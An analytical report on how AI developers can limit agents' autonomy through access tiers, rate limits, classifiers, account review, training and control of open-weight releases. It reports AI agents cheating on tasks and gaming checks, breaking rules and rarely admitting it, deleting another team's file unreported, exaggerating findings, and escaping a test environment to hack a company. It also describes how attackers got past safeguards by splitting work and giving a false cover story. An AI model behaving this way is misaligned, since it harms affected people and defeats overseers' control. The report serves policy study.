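OpenAI used to review applications before builders could launch them. In October 2022, it stopped making builders wait for approval, and on November 9 it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. AutoGPT came out less than five months later.

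Reviewing applications in advance is one of the few ways a developer can learn about permissions and approvals, because a reviewer can ask the builder who checks the program's actions. But it would be slow and expensive with so many builders, and a builder could change the scaffold after passing. OpenAI has brought back a narrower version of this review, which requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models but not for ordinary applications built on those models.

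Developers also use identity checks to decide who gets help with dangerous subjects. Anthropic may adjust its safeguards for applicants approved under its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. For example, a security company can apply if Anthropic's filters might otherwise block its requests for help finding software flaws.

The strictest form of tiered access is to withhold a model from nearly everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

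The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched for general use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. By November, the Fable and Mythos lines differed almost entirely in access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

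These tiers restrict capability, the one part of autonomy that a developer sets outright. While Mythos Preview was restricted, people without access couldn't build an agent with it, whatever scaffold they used. But neither tier determines what an agent may access or who must approve its actions. Fable and Mythos customers can both let an agent work on ordinary software all night, though Mythos customers get fewer refusals.

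### Rate limits and classifiers

A developer can cap how many requests an account makes per minute or how much it spends. A cap on requests per minute mainly restricts how many agents can run at once. Suppose an account may make 60 requests a minute and an agent makes one every ten seconds. Ten agents would reach the cap, but a single agent could run for eight hours, making 2,880 requests, without ever using more than a tenth of it.

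Spending caps are better at limiting the length of a run. If each request costs 5 cents, a $50 cap stops that agent after 1,000 requests, or a little under three hours. It would also stop a programmer who had read and approved every step, because the cap depends on usage, not supervision. A limit on the length of one conversation would be easy to avoid, because the scaffold sends the history with each request and can start a new conversation with a summary of the old one.

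Classifiers are automated filters that read requests or replies and flag or block some of them. They restrict what a model will do on particular subjects, and they can block a single tool call, such as a command that installs malware. Their main weakness is that most of their alarms can be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

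Reviewing a whole account gives a developer much more evidence than reviewing a single request. If an attacker divides the work into jobs that look harmless, the classifier might flag only 5% of them, but that is still 50 flags in 1,000 requests, while an innocent account would average one. The difficult cases are innocent accounts that look malicious, such as one belonging to a security company that attacks its own systems to test them. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review to detect misuse, and human reviewers are probably most useful in cases like these.

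### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organizations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

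The group built a scaffold that connected Claude to security tools, most of them ordinary and open-source. The scaffold kept track of the attack, divided it into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The group also told Claude that its members worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses.

Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The operators chose the targets and approved the major steps: moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords to get further into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

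Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could have worked by hand. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organizations. It hasn't disclosed how long the campaign ran before detection, only that the cover story hid it long enough for it to get started. Some of the work continued across sessions over several days.

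The case is good evidence that a developer can detect an autonomous attack from a pattern of requests even when the model doesn't detect it from any single request. We can't tell from it how often this works, because the report wouldn't include attacks that Anthropic missed. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details, and it has an interest in making its model and its monitoring look impressive.

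The attackers also kept a human in the loop. For most of the campaign, the operators were approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale, the same role that employees at a careful company would have. A rule requiring human approval of every consequential action wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the people giving approval wanted the harm. Such rules protect against an agent's mistakes, but stopping a malicious user takes account review and suspension.

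Suspension is the only measure that affects every part of autonomy at once, because closing an account stops all the agents using it, whatever their permissions. But the user can try to return with another account. Anthropic forbids this, as well as spreading malicious activity over several accounts, which suggests that people attempt both. A banned user can also go to another developer. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

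Developers now routinely catch people this way. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, links 37 designated groups to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. But a sustained pattern of attack is much easier to notice than one bad action in an otherwise ordinary job. Account review would have been unlikely to flag the gym agent before it cancelled the reservation.

### Training the model to ask or refuse

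A developer can use training to influence how agents behave, even without seeing the scaffold. Training can make a model refuse some tool calls, ask before taking an irreversible step, or leave alone things it can access but wasn't asked to change. It therefore affects approvals and the use of permissions, which most of the other measures barely affect.

The security startup Gray Swan measures a related behavior called reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that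 another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with some from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
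| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A company that switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra could expect far less cheating without changing any permission or approval rule. The drop probably wouldn't be 80-fold, because the company's jobs won't match Gray Swan's scenarios. The spread within Google's models suggests a lot depends on how a developer trains each model. Some of the spread could also come from differences in ability, since a weaker model may cheat on tasks it can't do honestly.

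These habits also matter outside benchmarks. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

The companies at the top of Gray Swan's ranking did less well in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and counted breaking a rule or going outside the permitted scope as cheating. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. All five models cheated, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models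 admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. A low rate on everyday jobs may therefore not carry over to tasks like hacking, which are themselves closer to rule-breaking.

The people who deploy agents can also undo some of this training without meaning to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, and 34% still cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

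These effects are large, and the developer controls none of the conditions that produced them. Whoever builds the team of agents decides whether they can see each other's work and how strict the checks are. The developer's training still affects how agents behave in other people's deployments. It makes bad behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out, and working with agents that behave badly can weaken its effect.

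### What the requests leave out

A developer that wanted to enforce a general rule about autonomy would have trouble telling who was following it. If an agent has a tool called "send_payment", the developer can see the tool's name and description, and when the model requests a payment. It can't see whether the bank account holds $20 or $2 million, whether a manager must confirm each transfer, or whether the transfer is a test with fake money. It could require the scaffold to report these details, but it would have to trust the builder to make the reports accurate.

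A developer can infer some things from timing. If results come back within a second of every tool call for six hours in the middle of the night, probably nobody is approving each call, though someone may be watching and ready to interrupt. If results take half a minute, the delay could be a person reading carefully, a person clicking "yes" without reading, or a slow test suite.

Even if a model always asks for confirmation, the check only works if a person answers. A scaffold can reply "yes" automatically, and the provider receives the same text as if a person had replied. Google's terms forbid this, but Google cannot reliably detect it from the text alone.

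Users can also divide work so that no single reviewer sees enough of it. They can split it among accounts, among requests as the espionage group did, or among providers as MJ Rathbun's operator did. They may not intend to evade review, since many builders use a cheap model for simple steps and a better one for hard steps. To reconstruct the work, the companies would have to share information about their customers. Anthropic shared some with industry partners after the espionage case, but only once it knew what it was looking for.

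Resale adds another party between the developer and the user. Anthropic's policy applies to people who get Claude through a cloud company or an authorized reseller, but Anthropic can't necessarily see what they do. When a cloud company hosts the model, it receives the requests, and what the developer can see depends on the arrangement between the two companies. Similarly, under Google Cloud's *Service terms*, if a customer's data is in a reseller's account, Google's agreement with the reseller determines how Google may access and use it. Anthropic also bans unauthorized resale and services that misrepresent which product is sending the requests, so it presumably can't always tell which scaffold is using its model.

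Privacy terms also limit monitoring, though they usually leave some room for it. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts and replies for a limited period, solely to detect violations and meet legal requirements. That is long enough to investigate a burst of attacks, but less helpful if an agent does a little harm each month, because the early evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks. Keeping everything forever would preserve that evidence, but it would also mean storing the private files of every company that uses a coding agent.

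### "AI safety is not a model property"

Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from a criminal phishing for passwords, and a developer can't train the model to refuse the criminal without also refusing the marketer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email filters that scan for malicious links.

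The espionage case fits their argument well. Anthropic said Claude was "extensively trained to avoid harmful behaviors", but the attackers got around that training by supplying a false context. Scanning a network is a normal part of a security test, and no single request would have shown that the network's owner hadn't agreed to it.

A developer that offers its model through an API has context that the model lacks. It can see who pays for an account, what the account did last week, and whether many requests that look harmless individually add up to something harmful. Anthropic used this kind of context to catch the group after the model had failed to. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenses belong outside the model, but the developer can still run some of those defenses.

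A model running as an agent also receives more context than one asked only to write an email. An agent that sends a phishing message and then reads the replies has to pass the stolen passwords back to the model. To hide this from the model, an attacker has to divide the job into smaller pieces, which makes the agent less useful and the attack harder. The espionage group managed this, but with considerable resources and a custom scaffold.

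The argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. An agent doesn't need to know its user's intentions to check before deleting another team's file. Developers can train this kind of caution, and Gray Swan's results are strong evidence that models differ enormously in such habits. Vaid's experiments partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the same model behaved very differently depending on its surroundings, but training a model to be more cautious can still be worthwhile even if its caution depends on context.

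Premise 3 is therefore true of only some kinds of restraint. A developer can withhold capabilities, make its model more careful, and find and ban some of the people who misuse it on a large scale. It can't reliably tell whether an ordinary agent has a supervisor, so it couldn't enforce a rule that every agent must have one. The closest rule it could enforce is a cap on usage, which would also stop people who supervise their agents closely.

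## Open-weight models and how long a restriction binds

Someone whose account OpenAI or Anthropic has closed can download an open-weight model and run it in the same scaffold. Premise 5 of the case for restraint is that this substitute is too weak for the job or arrives too late to matter. Whether that's true depends mainly on the capability lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Most recent estimates fall between two and seven months.

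### How to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare release dates. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general ability and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No better open-weight model had followed by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

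A single release can change the lag a lot. On a related index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, almost ten months behind, the widest gap among the models it tracks. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month later and was 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's ranking also depends on the index used. Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose scores Raschka used, publishes a second index for comparing new releases. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on it, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. On Raschka's index, Kimi was level with Fable 5.1. Raschka avoided the second index because its tests change between versions, which makes it unreliable for comparing models over time.

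Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag with a method that allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it compared the best open-weight model so far with the models that had previously held the record. It recalculated all the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up with a record holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag on this lenient test averaged four months. A stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's main score to be higher, raises the average to six months.

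Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions aren't public, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't measure the lag behind unreleased models.

The lag varies by subject as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had reached 171.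 Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and two more points would have put GLM-5.3 level with GPT-5.5 and cut the lag to just under six months. I wouldn't read much into a one-month difference between two estimates.

### The lag on long agent tasks

Most of these benchmarks consist of fairly short tasks, but an agent has to carry a job through hundreds of steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how far two open-weight models lag on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish.

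One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On the short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

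DeepSeek V4-Pro had the same problem to a greater degree. It was about five months behind on short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

The lag between frontier and open-weight models seems to be longer for agents than for models answering short questions. The evidence is fairly weak, because AISI has few simulated networks and can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks also had no defenders trying to catch the attacker. But an older result from METR points to a similar lag. On its largely software tasks, DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of working autonomously as frontier models from late 2024.

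### What a few months are worth

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in what agents can do. Suppose the best closed models have a time horizon of *H* and horizons double every *d* months. An open-weight model that lags by *L* months now has the horizon the best closed models had *L* months ago, which is *H* / 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

The table uses the figures from Kinniment and colleagues, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a frontier of 27 hours.

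| Lag | Estimate it comes from | Closed horizon divided by open horizon | Open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro in December | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6.5 months | Barry, cybersecurity | 3.5 | 8 hours |
| 7 months | AISI, 20-hour simulated attack | 3.8 | 7 hours |

Nobody measured these horizons directly, so they are illustrative. The calculation assumes that horizons have grown at a steady rate and that open-weight models trail by as much on METR's software tasks as on the tests in the table. The second assumption is doubtful, and if open-weight models do relatively badly on long tasks, the 15-hour figure is too high. The ratios are a bit more trustworthy than the hours, because they would not change if every estimate of how long a task takes a person were too high by the same factor.

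Faster progress makes the same lag more valuable to whoever has the better model. When horizons doubled every seven months, a lag of six and a half months meant the better model's horizon was 1.9 times as long. At the current rate, it's 3.5 times as long. A restriction therefore withholds more than it used to, but it doesn't bind for any longer, because the lag is still six and a half months.

A restriction doesn't bind at all for older abilities. If frontier models could first do a task *T* months ago and open-weight models trail them by *L* months, withholding closed models keeps the task out of reach for about *L* − *T* more months. That number is negative for anything frontier models could already do a year ago. Closed models reached a one-hour horizon in March 2025, so no agreement among frontier developers could now stop people from running unattended agents on jobs of that length.

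This applies to much of the harm agents have done. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation in August 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6. By then, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had been out for about two months and matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, so it could probably have done the same thing. Premise 5 holds only for the newest abilities, and only for a few months, so it is false of most of what agents do today.

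A pause shortens closed models' lead over open-weight ones. If closed models are three months ahead and all their developers stop for six weeks while everyone else continues, they lose half that lead. After a three-month pause, anyone could download the best model. This assumes that open-weight developers keep up their pace during the pause. Some may train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), in which case the pause would slow them too.

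### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Developers can also finish a model and withhold it from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Five months later, Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks on its own. In the meantime, selected organizations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

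The restriction may have bound for slightly longer than five months, because in October GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index (160 versus 165). But GLM-5.3 is good enough to be dangerous. The code for a security fix can become public before users receive the update, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

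Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made the argument against restriction in June, when intelligence allies including the US and Britain were already warning organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. The argument was premature then. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren's argument was much stronger by September.

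I think the restriction was still worth having, because defenders could use the time to find and repair flaws. A flaw repaired in June is no use to an attacker in September. Limits on ordinary autonomy don't have this advantage. If developers could stop everyone for five months from running agents overnight without approval, users would be about as careless at the end as at the start, unless somebody used the delay to build better permissions or pass a law.

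### Hardware, hosts and reliability

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a Chinese news report (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a compressed version needs about 1.4. Just holding the compressed weights would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a government can afford that, but very few hobbyists can.

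Hobbyists do have smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, and holds for agents, the formula gives an agent on a home computer a horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of the frontier's 27. That's a big restriction compared with the frontier, but it wouldn't much limit a program that reads someone's email and sends replies.

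More efficient training and smaller models don't necessarily shrink open-weight models' lag behind closed ones, because leading developers benefit from them too. A method that halves the computing power needed for a given ability lets a newcomer reach last year's frontier more cheaply, but it also lets a company with far more chips push the frontier further. So more and more people can use a given ability, even if the best closed models stay just as far ahead.

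Most people who want a large open-weight model rent it from a host, which could review and close accounts much as a frontier developer does. But customers can easily move to another host, so these restrictions would stop a determined user only if every host refused them and they couldn't run the model privately.

Price mostly encourages people to switch to open-weight models. One 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model also got less far, but even on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The newest open-weight models aren't always so cheap. Willison notes that Moonshot charges the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, which is half the price of Opus 5.5.

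Reliability is probably the best reason not to switch. Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. That was above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and less than a point below Opus 5.5. But Kimi ranked only 13th overall on Agent Arena, though first among open-weight models, 问舟 reports. That ranking is based on more than 17,500 real sessions and uses signs such as a user confirming that a job is done, complaining, or correcting the agent. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones, according to Mantell and Stewart.

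Programming is an exception, at least on tests. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, solved nearly all the tasks in the experiment by Dan and colleagues. A substitute's unreliability also matters less to some users than to others. A bank can't use an agent that loses one payment in 20, but someone sending phishing emails can make up for failures by sending more.

### Who uses open-weight models

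People almost certainly run open-weight models on a large scale, though usage figures are hard to compare. Fireworks, a company that hosts these models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about twice the volume OpenAI's API handled in March. The comparison excludes ChatGPT, and token volume is a poor measure of which agents matter most, because a cheap model can process billions of tokens sorting documents.

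Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain the most in repetitive work. Closed developers may keep an edge elsewhere by continually training their models on user feedback, which publishers of downloadable models mostly don't receive. Interconnects also observes that many people keep paying for the best closed models even as open models improve, because the closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The prominent agents in the AI Agent Index fit this pattern.

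Habit therefore helps developers restrain ordinary customers. If Claude asked for confirmation before every payment, most companies that use it would probably accept that rather than rebuild their agents around Kimi, and the rule would prevent many accidents. But open-weight models may still be a good fallback despite their low share of usage, because people who can get the best model have no reason to use the second best. A criminal whose account Anthropic has just closed has a reason to switch, and for harms that a single agent can cause, that one person matters more than all the customers who stay.

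### Licenses and refusals

The developer of an open-weight model can still attach a license. RedMonk (2026) distinguishes fully open models, which come with a standard open-source license such as MIT or Apache, from models whose weights are public under other terms. Standard open-source licenses allow any use, so a fully open model has no usage policy. Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, and Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted.

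Like a usage policy, a restrictive license mainly influences companies with something to lose. It is even harder to enforce, because the developer can't see violations and has no account to close if it hears of one. The developer could sue, but it would first have to find out who was running the model.

Built-in refusals don't hold up much better. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply, though they often don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

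In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to publish such a comparison, but AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered it.

Training probably holds up better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If a developer trained an open-weight model to check before deleting another team's files, most users would leave that habit alone because it protects them too. Only people who found it annoying or wanted to do damage would bother to remove it. An open-weight developer can therefore make millions of agents more careful, including ones it doesn't know about, but it can't guarantee how any particular agent will act.

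### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

All of this depends on somebody continuing to publish the weights of strong models, and most of the recent ones came from China. Chinese developers have shown a few signs of more caution. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists some of the larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, as available only through an API.

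None of this amounts to a retreat, since Moonshot and Z.ai both eventually published their weights, and a 12-day delay hardly changes a lag of months. Financial pressure could change their minds more than safety concerns do, because a company that gives its best model away has to compete with every host that can run it. Interconnects also treats the long-term path of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. That path is hard to forecast, but I haven't seen good evidence that companies will generally stop releasing weights.

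If Chinese developers stopped publishing open-weight models, American ones would partly replace them. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a successor might match Kimi's current level by early spring. If everyone stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. After a year at the current rate, the time horizon of closed models would be ten times what it is now, while that of open-weight models would stay roughly the same. A restriction on the newest abilities could then bind for years, or for as long as no developer resumed publishing. The models already published would stay available to anyone who had kept a copy.

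## Developers that build and sell their own agents

Someone who wants an agent to fix software can connect Claude to an outside scaffold such as OpenCode, or subscribe to Claude Code. Claude Code is a first-party agent, meaning the company that trained its model also builds and sells the agent. Anthropic wrote Claude Code's scaffold and chose its default permissions.

A developer that sells its own agents makes decisions that scaffold builders would otherwise make, and it competes with its own customers. Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly cut off rival products' access to Claude or changed the price of that access. These disputes are good evidence of how much control a developer has over access and what it uses that control for.

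### From models to agents

OpenAI's Operator, which controlled a web browser, became part of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI also sells Codex for programming. Google's agents include Gemini CLI. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed computer use and browsing first among the model's strengths. By December 2026, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's was Gemini 4.

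Claude Code came out in early 2025 and was a niche product for most of the year, according to VentureBeat. It became much more popular around the end of the year, largely because of a plugin named after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum. The plugin runs Claude in a loop, feeding each failure back to it until the code passes its tests. So users found a way to make even a first-party agent run longer.

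### What a developer gains by owning the scaffold

A developer can train its model to work with a particular scaffold. METR found no clear gain in ability from this when it compared Claude Code with a basic loop, but it may help with safety. One example is auto-review, the Codex option in which a second model checks the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of what Astra does after this reviewer rejects an action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or gets around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. An outside builder can add a reviewer too, but can't train a closed model to respect it. (A model that has learned to respect OpenAI's reviewer may well respect other people's, though nobody seems to have tested this.)

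The developer also learns more from its own product than from its API, where it sees only text. In its own scaffold, it can also record when users approve, reject or interrupt an action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting bad behavior by simulating deployment with internal Codex traffic. In 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer subscribers for permission to train on their data, with the setting on by default.

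A developer that runs its own agent can also reach the user directly. OpenAI deployed Astra with a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops those that look unauthorized. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task that came through the API stops. Stopping is the cautious choice there because OpenAI can't rely on an outside scaffold to pass a question on to its user.

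This makes outside scaffolds less convenient. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In Codex, a false alarm might require only a click from the user, but in an outside scaffold it could make them lose the whole job.

Price is probably a bigger advantage. Anthropic's largest individual plan cost $200 a month in early 2026. VentureBeat quoted a user who said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. The Decoder calls the subscription limits heavily subsidized. But API prices may include a large margin, so Anthropic may not be losing money on these customers.

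An agent can spend $200 within hours at API prices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens. At that price, a request with 50,000 input tokens would cost 15 cents, and $200 would pay for about 1,300 requests. An agent making one request every ten seconds would spend that in under four hours, before counting the cost of the replies. Discounts for repeated text would make the money last longer.

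If the cheap plan works only with the developer's scaffold, many people will use that scaffold and keep its default permissions. The developer can change those defaults for all of them in one update. It can't change the defaults in OpenCode or OpenClaw, even when every request goes to the developer's model.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, for $3 billion, but it never completed the purchase. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason for the cut. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

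Kaplan's second reason, a shortage of computing power, may have been true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. The American Bazaar noted that three rival coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models from launch, while Windsurf had none. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity.

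The effect on users depended on the model. Windsurf stopped offering the Claude 3 models to free users unless they supplied their own API key, and it promoted Google's Gemini as a stable alternative. It quickly found other companies to host the Claude 3 models but still lacked direct access to Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Users needed their own key to use Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf. Within weeks, Windsurf had restored direct access for paying customers.

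Anthropic's refusal therefore mattered most for its newest models, which Windsurf couldn't get from another host. The refusal applied only to Windsurf as a company, so anyone with an API key could still run the same model in Windsurf's scaffold.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test their safety responses, which Anthropic considered a breach of its ban on using Claude to build competing products. In January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote in an internal memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. An intermediary can hide its users from a developer, but the xAI case suggests that the developer can block a particular customer if the intermediary cooperates.

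### Claude subscriptions in outside scaffolds

Disputes over subscriptions affected many more people. OpenCode let users log in with a Claude subscription by sending Anthropic's servers the same identifying information as the official product, Claude Code. In January 2026, Anthropic started blocking tools that did this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the tools caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Many users suspected the real reason was money, since an outside scaffold could run all night on a flat fee without Claude Code's speed limits.

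The block worked, but Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to reverse those bans.

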